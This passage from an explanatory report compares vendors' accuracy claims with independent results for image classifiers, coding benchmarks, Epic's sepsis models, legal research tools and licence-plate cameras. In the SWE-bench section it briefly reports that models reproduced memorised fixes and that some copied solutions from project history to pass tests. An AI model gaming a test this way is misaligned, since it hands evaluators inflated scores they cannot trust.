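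Accuracy can also fall with time. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, researchers tested a model that distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. Its AUC on standard images fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers considered vaccination, age, sex and severity of illness as possible reasons, so the passage of time was not the only change.

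New data can also be easier. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a model did better on outside images than on images from its own source, with AUCs 5% to 11% higher. The researchers traced this to the labels, because human readers had agreed on more of the outside images. A vendor that dropped every document its testers disagreed about would get a similar increase in measured accuracy.

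In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild exactly the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

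Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. This suggests that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old pictures over the years, since recent models would then have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in the way Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets for difficulty. After correcting it, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

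The models ranked in nearly the same order on both ImageNet tests. If this held for document tools, the insurer could use vendors' scores on a shared test to choose a product, but could still badly misjudge how many errors it would make.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered ten datasets in which models do worse on new places, times or people. In one, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. The datasets are not a representative sample, because the researchers included only those in which performance dropped substantially. They also list cases in which it did not, such as recognising objects on the road in different locations. With Amazon reviews, performance dropped substantially when the reviewers changed, but not appreciably when the product category or period changed. Some differences between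 a vendor's data and a buyer's are therefore harmless, and it may not be obvious in advance which ones.

### The same model in different software

In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, the puzzle games stay the same and only the harness (the software around the model) changes. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

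| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best under each harness and come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort level, scores differ by 36 to 81 points between the harnesses. TNW points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

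In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the earlier play instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The reported scores are for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

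Both of Astra's scores can be right, because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, without any company's special features. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings of its own products because those settings best match real use. That is reasonable for customers who will use them, but OpenAI also has an interest in the higher figure, which it chose for its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize now reports both.

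The insurer should ask for the accuracy of the set-up it is going to run. The vendor's test software might have straightened each scan and given the tool any earlier letters from the same customer. If the insurer's installation sends each document on its own, the 96% is correct for the vendor's test set-up but not for the one the insurer bought. The effect would probably be smaller than in the games, where a model scores better if it retains information from many moves earlier. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, changing the set-up changed overall accuracy by only about two points.

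### The same outputs with a different judge

A system's measured accuracy can change even if its outputs don't. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. An AI system writes a change to the code, called a patch, and gets credit if the patch passes automated tests. In a working project, a maintainer responsible for the code decides whether to accept a patch.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their judgement is an imperfect reference standard.

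METR allowed for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated tests' scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI patches with human ones, but a manager who wants to know how many patches will be sent back for more work needs the unadjusted figure.

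Some rejections were about style, on which maintainers may differ, but others were for patches that broke other code or failed to fix the bug. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were about half their test scores. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, so judging patches by maintainer review instead of tests can also change which product looks best.

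The study probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in practice. The AI models had one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

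Automated tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers checked 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The o3 model had failed to solve all 138 consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A good programmer could therefore fail about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, through no fault of their own.

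METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid patches. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some problems. The models must have seen these in training, which is the leakage described earlier. Overly strict tests lower the score and leakage raises it, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

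OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review confirmed by researchers found that 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests and incomplete instructions, but some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

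By then, the leading score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that score, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed a broken task because the test was lax, or by guessing what the test required, or because it had seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who audited the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

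A vendor of document software may also score its tests automatically. The scoring program might count a document as correct because it is in the right folder, even if it is attached to the wrong customer's claim and the insurer's staff would reject it. It might also count a document as wrong when it is in a second folder that the staff would accept.

### Why the size of a gap doesn't carry over

The insurer can't use these experiments to predict how far below 96% its own accuracy will be, because many of the researchers chose cases in which they expected trouble. Koh and colleagues wanted datasets with large drops, Eniolade wanted a severe test, and OpenAI examined problems that a model had failed. An average of their results would therefore be a poor guide to an ordinary purchase.

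The results are also in different units. The pneumonia model's AUC fell by 0.116 between its own hospitals and Indiana, while the Brier score changed at the Dutch hospitals. Neither change can be converted into a number of misfiled documents.

Adding up the effects of separate changes doesn't give their combined effect, because one change can alter the effect of another. In the ARC-AGI-3 table, the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort. A buyer's cases, software and rules usually all differ from the vendor's. Measuring the combined effect requires testing the actual product where people use it, as researchers have done with the Epic sepsis models in American hospitals.

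The insurer could still use the method to find out where its own gap comes from. It could first run the vendor's 500 documents through its own installation. Any change in the score beyond the variation between repeated runs would come from the set-up. Its staff could then mark the same outputs by the insurer's filing rules to isolate the effect of scoring. Finally, it could test a random sample of its own post with the same installation and rules. Any further change in the score, beyond sampling error, would come from the documents. A problem with the set-up may need only a change of settings, whereas a problem with the documents may need refitting or more review.

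## Independent validation studies of products on sale

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for warning signs. One of the most common programs comes from Epic Systems, which also sells the electronic record system that the program uses. Several research teams have tested the program in hospitals that use it, so we can compare Epic's figures with independent results.

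### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model with data from three health care organizations. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every few minutes, and sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time of the first independent test.

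Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

Michigan's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. The published counts give this table:

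| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and 12% of the alerts were correct. The 12% follows roughly from the other two measures and the prevalence of 7%:

positive predictive value = (0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.0231 / 0.1812 = 12.7%

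The small difference comes from rounding, mainly because the exact prevalence was 6.6%. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model's overall accuracy was 80%, whereas never giving an alert would have been right in 93% of stays.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the study's threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it missed at Michigan. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the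 model ranks patients by risk across all thresholds.

Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but did not receive antibiotics in time. Wong and colleagues cited the same number against the model, because 183 is only 7% of the patients with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 38 stays for every such patient. Whether that is worth the staff's time depends on how long each check takes and how much an earlier warning helps, and an AUC measures neither.

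### What counted as sepsis, and when

Epic and the Michigan researchers also used different reference standards. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, although clinicians miss some cases. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

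Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another hospital study, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. This supports the view that the definition matters, but the patients were different too, so we can't attribute the whole difference from Michigan's 0.63 to the codes.

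The effect of timing is clearer because researchers have measured it within one hospital. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took 77,582 stays at Michigan and changed only the cutoff time for counting the model's scores. They used the highest score up to each cutoff and kept the alert threshold at 6.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
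|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff first ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital did better than Epic's figure or slightly worse than guessing, depending on the stopping point. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. An alert after that point may be correct, but the doctor already suspects sepsis.

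Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It differs from the leakage of test questions into training data because here the inputs contain a trace of the answer. Label leakage may not explain the whole drop, since the record contains fewer test results early in a stay and any model would have less information to use. Even so, a hospital that wants a warning before its staff suspect anything needs the figure in the last row of the table, and a vendor could truthfully report the one in the first row instead.

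The insurer could have the same problem if the vendor's 500 test documents came from another company's archive. Clerks there might have stamped each page with the name of the department that handled it. A tool that read the stamps would do well on the archive but would find none on the morning's post.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

Michigan might have been a difficult place for the model. Researchers from three universities examined version 1 at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer, and multiple illnesses. One explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

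This is the spectrum effect, since a change in prevalence alone would not have changed the AUC. The patients without sepsis at these hospitals were probably sicker too, so they resembled the patients who had it. The researchers suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. If so, the warnings would be least reliable at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

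### Version 2, with local training

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible kind of model. Each hospital can train it further on its own past patients, which is the local refitting that could close the insurer's gap. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Epic had said in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. To compare the four health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

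| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the vendor figure and the independent result had almost disappeared. Michigan's result was just below Epic's range, Oregon's was within it, and the other two sites' results were above it. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, so even that version would have matched Epic's original claim at one site, though it would have fallen far short at another.

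A buyer still couldn't have predicted its own results from Epic's range. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At all four sites, at least 74% of the patients with alerts did not have sepsis.

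The workload looks heavier if we count individual scores, which the model updates every 15 minutes. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts considerably, but the proportion of correct alerts remained low.

These figures exclude some patients whom hospitals still have to treat. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up between 10% of sepsis cases (at Emory) and 30% (at Michigan). If Michigan counts them as missed, the model caught about 42% of its sepsis cases at the chosen threshold instead of 60%.

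The study may also have overstated accuracy because the hospitals were already acting on the alerts. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order both and help turn the patient into a confirmed case. The researchers think the effect was probably limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2 and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by only one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1 did clearly worse in the comparable Michigan test, where its AUC dropped to 0.47.

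### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently, hiding its scores from clinicians so that alerts could not influence them. The model scored 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. The hospitals had trained it on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters. The researchers evaluated these scores against three established definitions of sepsis.

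| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; also the definition used to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis, from the strictest to the broadest, more than doubles the number of patients counted as having it and moves the AUC by up to nine points. Epic's own tests, which used Sepsis-3, gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 and a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. Using the same definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 and a positive predictive value of 20%. A hospital that bought the model to improve its official quality results would care more about SEP-1, for which the AUC was higher but a smaller share of alerts was correct. At the thresholds that best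 balanced missed cases and false alerts, 6.8% of alerts were correct under SEP-1, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3.

The AUC of 0.89 also depends heavily on which patients are in the test. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had visited the emergency department and gone home, and many of them would have been easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, a group that included 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. A hospital that intends to use the model only on its wards should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

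The timing problem also affects version 2 to some extent. Under Sepsis-3, its AUC fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, though it did not fall when the cutoff was the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. Doctors often order a lactate test when they are worried about sepsis, so the model may be less useful before they become worried.

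### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most of these results are based on one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Nurses and doctors instead see a series of alerts at particular times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on the same 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each correct one when counted by patient, but an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each correct one when counted by prediction.

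They argue that counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is. For a patient who develops sepsis, the method keeps only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis starts and ignores any false alarm from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

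The 0.62 may be too pessimistic as a general figure. Dutta and colleagues also counted by prediction and got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and the four-system study got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve. Their methods differed from those of Tuttle and colleagues, who left out the first two hours, when alerts were most common, and averaged AUCs calculated separately for each hour of the stay. Patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time are more alike than patients at different stages, so they are harder to rank. The Tuttle study also used a version that had not been trained on local data, and it is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

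In the study's data, suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. A hospital that silences alerts to spare its staff has changed the product, so earlier test results no longer apply.

Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why version 2 held up so well at their hospitals. But the untrained version reached 0.86, within Epic's range, when Tuttle and colleagues counted by patient. Local training may well help, but these studies can't show how much, because none of them compared the trained and untrained versions on the same patients.

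### Other medical tools

Researchers at Northwell Health have combined independent tests of several other prediction tools that Epic sells. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that their meta-analysis included 22 studies, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUC was 0.79 for patient deterioration, 0.76 for end-of-life care, 0.70 for unplanned readmissions, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. These averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. For three tools, including the sepsis model, the average was below the range of uncertainty that Epic had reported.

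Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 results for its current sepsis model in four health systems. The reply is reasonable for version 2, because the Northwell researchers searched for studies published up to August 2025 and could not have included those results. But more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 that month, so the old studies remained relevant to them. A buyer who reads a validation study has to check whether it tested the version in the contract.

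*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluates a model for children in emergency departments at two sites of a large paediatric health system. With the alert threshold and timing that staff used, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported. The researchers attribute this to local workflows, documentation habits and differences between patients. Sepsis was also rare, with 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits after the model's introduction. At that prevalence, only about 3% of alerts from a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct.

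The children may still have benefited. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and the first fluids came about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, including the meetings staff held after each alert. The results do suggest that a tool can be worth using even if it falls short of its advertised accuracy.

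Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, is the best example of a model that stayed accurate at a new site. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, in a different kind of hospital from Duke's, and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. The team included people from Duke, so the test was external but not fully independent. A high AUC is also easier to reach in emergency departments, because many patients there are clearly not septic. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, so Sepsis Watch might also do less well in intensive care.

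### Legal research tools

Outside medicine, the best-known independent test of products on sale is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from what they find. The companies had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or as giving hallucination-free citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the versions available in 2024 on 202 legal questions.

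An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, a general chatbot model without access to a legal database, on 43%. About 65% of the answers from Lexis+ AI and 42% of Westlaw's were both correct and properly supported. The answers in neither group were incomplete, for example because the tool declined to answer. Because the test had 202 questions, Lexis+ AI's true hallucination rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%.

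LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations and that it had never promised perfect answers. The distinction matters because a link can lead to a genuine court decision that doesn't support the answer, so one answer in six can be unreliable even if every citation exists. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a statement about the answers would have checked too little. Thomson Reuters said its own tests reflected how customers use the product and showed an accuracy of about 90%. Some of the Stanford questions were deliberately hard, including ones with a false premise, such as a question about a ruling that never happened. The Stanford result is therefore not an estimate of the error rate at an ordinary law firm. The 90% figure applies only to firms whose questions resemble the ones Thomson Reuters used.

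Thomson Reuters had also objected that an earlier version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of the Westlaw tool. The researchers could not get access to the Westlaw tool then, and added it once the company granted access. The vendors have changed their products since 2024, so the rates above may not apply to the current versions.

### How large the gap usually is

Reviews of many systems give a better idea of the usual gap than a few famous products do. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms for medical images, comparing how each performed on data from its original source and on outside data. On outside data, 81% did at least slightly worse. About half lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10.

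Version 1 of Epic's model lost between 0.13 and 0.20 at Michigan, so the most famous case is much worse than the typical one. About a fifth of the algorithms in the review did as well or better on outside data. Many of the reviewed algorithms were research projects rather than products, and the review compared two sets of published results, not a sales claim with a customer's experience. The insurer therefore can't use the review to work out how many points to subtract from 96%, but it suggests that accuracy is more likely to fall than rise, and that a small loss is more likely than a large one.

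Published studies may exaggerate the gap. A hospital has more reason to publish when a product used in hundreds of hospitals fails than when it matches the vendor's figure. The choice of hospitals may also widen the gap, because academic medical centres have the staff and data to run these studies and also treat very sick patients. In the four-system study, version 2 had its two lowest AUCs at the sites that were single academic centres. Smaller hospitals might have found a smaller gap, or none.

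There are also reasons to think the published record is too favourable. Vendors can withhold bad results, and developers who test their own system at a new site may be quicker to publish a success than a failure. Wong and colleagues complained in 2021 of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". A hospital that tries a tool and cancels the contract may never publish anything. We can't tell which bias is larger without seeing the unpublished results.

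Registering a study in advance, as the Stanford researchers did, makes it harder to change the questions or scoring once the results are in, but it does nothing about tests that a vendor ran privately. The insurer could ask the vendor for results from every customer that has tested the tool, including those that decided against it. If the vendor can provide results only from satisfied customers, the insurer should give their average little weight.

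## Audits, public records and enforcement cases

A private customer that finds a product inaccurate can keep the result to itself, but public bodies often have to release their records. Journalists and auditors have used these records to find out how AI products perform in ordinary use. Consumer protection agencies can also investigate a vendor and ask for the evidence behind its claims.

### Licence plates in Roseville

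Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Its software compares each plate with a hotlist of stolen cars and cars linked to serious crimes, and alerts the police when it finds a match. Flock says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of licence plate characters in optimal conditions.

The police in Roseville, California, analysed 1,427 Flock camera alerts from 2023 and 2024 and reported that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. Business Insider examined hundreds of pages of police records and compared these results with Flock's accuracy claim. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* quotes the Business Insider article at length.

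The 96% and the 71% seem to contradict each other, but both can be true. Flock counted characters, and the police counted alerts. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, and the camera has to get all of them right. If it has a 96% chance of reading each one correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is

0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75

About one plate in four would then contain an error. In practice, errors probably cluster, because dirt or blur makes several characters hard to read at once. The share of plates that are entirely right could be as high as 96% if all the errors fell on the same few plates, and would be 72% if no plate had more than one. Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. If those were also figures for single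 characters, between 60% and 93% of plates would be entirely right.

Most misreads go unnoticed because the wrong plate number isn't on the hotlist. The few that match a wanted plate produce false alerts, and these can outnumber the correct ones because so few passing cars are wanted. Suppose a million cars pass the cameras, 100 of them are wanted, and one misread in 1,000 matches a plate on the list. The cameras correctly read the plates of 75 wanted cars, which gives 75 correct alerts. They also misread the plates of about 250,000 other cars, which gives about 250 false alerts.

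| What is counted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Characters | 96% |
| Whole plates | 75% |
| Alerts | 23% |

In this example, 77% of the alerts are wrong, slightly more than in Roseville. Low prevalence is the reason, as it was for the false sepsis alerts. The number of wanted cars and the rate of accidental matches are invented, so the calculation shows only that Flock's figure is compatible with the police's. Testing whether the Roseville cameras read 96% of characters correctly would require checking a random sample of all the plates they read. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) warns that the 71% does not apply to every plate the cameras photographed.

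The alerts also can't show how many wanted cars the cameras missed. In the example, they missed 25 out of 100. Roseville's police recorded several cases of the cameras missing cars that officers were looking for, including cars linked to mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli, but there is no count of all the misses.

Some drivers also appear in the count more than once. The cameras flagged one man at least six times because they read a 9 on his plate as an 8, which matched a wanted car. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause, but the alerts continued. A system that makes the same mistake whenever a case recurs can produce many errors from a few unusual cases. This could happen to the insurer if its tool kept misreading one broker's template.

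An accuracy figure for reading a plate's characters may not count errors in identifying its state. Flock's system got the state wrong in about one read in ten in a 2021 test by the research firm IPVM, according to a Business Insider account quoted by Techdirt. IPVM said that Flock then blocked it from buying cameras for testing. Flock may have improved its software since 2021, but outsiders will find that harder to check if they can't buy the product.

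### Flock's reply

Flock blamed much of the problem on what it called a "particularly unique deployment". Roseville used older cameras and mounted them higher and farther from the traffic than Flock usually recommends. The city also had them photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid recording people's faces.

These conditions may explain many of the misreads, but the police used the product under these conditions. A buyer in Roseville's position would have needed to test the product with the same cameras at the planned height and distance.

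Flock also says that performance in Roseville has improved significantly, but Business Insider reported that the police disputed this. According to Davis Vanguard, the department has not confirmed an improvement because its data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In April 2025, a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. People are more likely to complain after a bad week, so this can't establish a trend, but it shows that the problem persisted then.

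Roseville's police nevertheless say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers must then see the plate themselves and read it back to the dispatcher before stopping anyone. If the department's records are complete, reviewers caught every misread, and the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of similar misreads would get past them. Reviewers checked an average of 3.4 alerts for each correct match.

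Reviewing a license plate alert is unusually easy because officers can compare it with the plate on the car. The review can still fail if officers act before they check. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes how a misread in Sherwood, Arkansas, led officers to detain a couple at gunpoint while their baby was in the back seat. The institute campaigns on the issue and collects cases in which something went wrong, so its list can't show how often reviewers miss a misread.

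### Correct readings of outdated lists

An automatic licence plate reader (ALPR) can read a plate correctly and still flag a car that isn't stolen. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when Los Angeles police cameras read plates about 210 million times. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed that the car wasn't stolen. Another 337 alerts, about twice as many, led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle.

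The cause was the hotlist. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, many plates had stayed on it after the police recovered the car or learned that it was not stolen, so officers could stop the lawful owner. The Los Angeles police replied that such errors generally result from delays outside their control, for example when another police force is slow to remove a plate.

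Some press coverage confused this with misreading, but a camera that read every character correctly would have raised the same alerts. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the 161 cases to Flock's cameras. The alerts came from cameras inside police cars, which Axon supplies.

A reviewer who compares the photograph with the hotlist would not catch these errors either, because the two match. Roseville's call to the agency that listed the car might catch some, if that agency's records are up to date. Similarly, the insurer's tool could read a policy number correctly but send the letter to the wrong team because the insurer's database still shows last year's policy type. The vendor would count that as a success, and so would an employee who relied on the same database.

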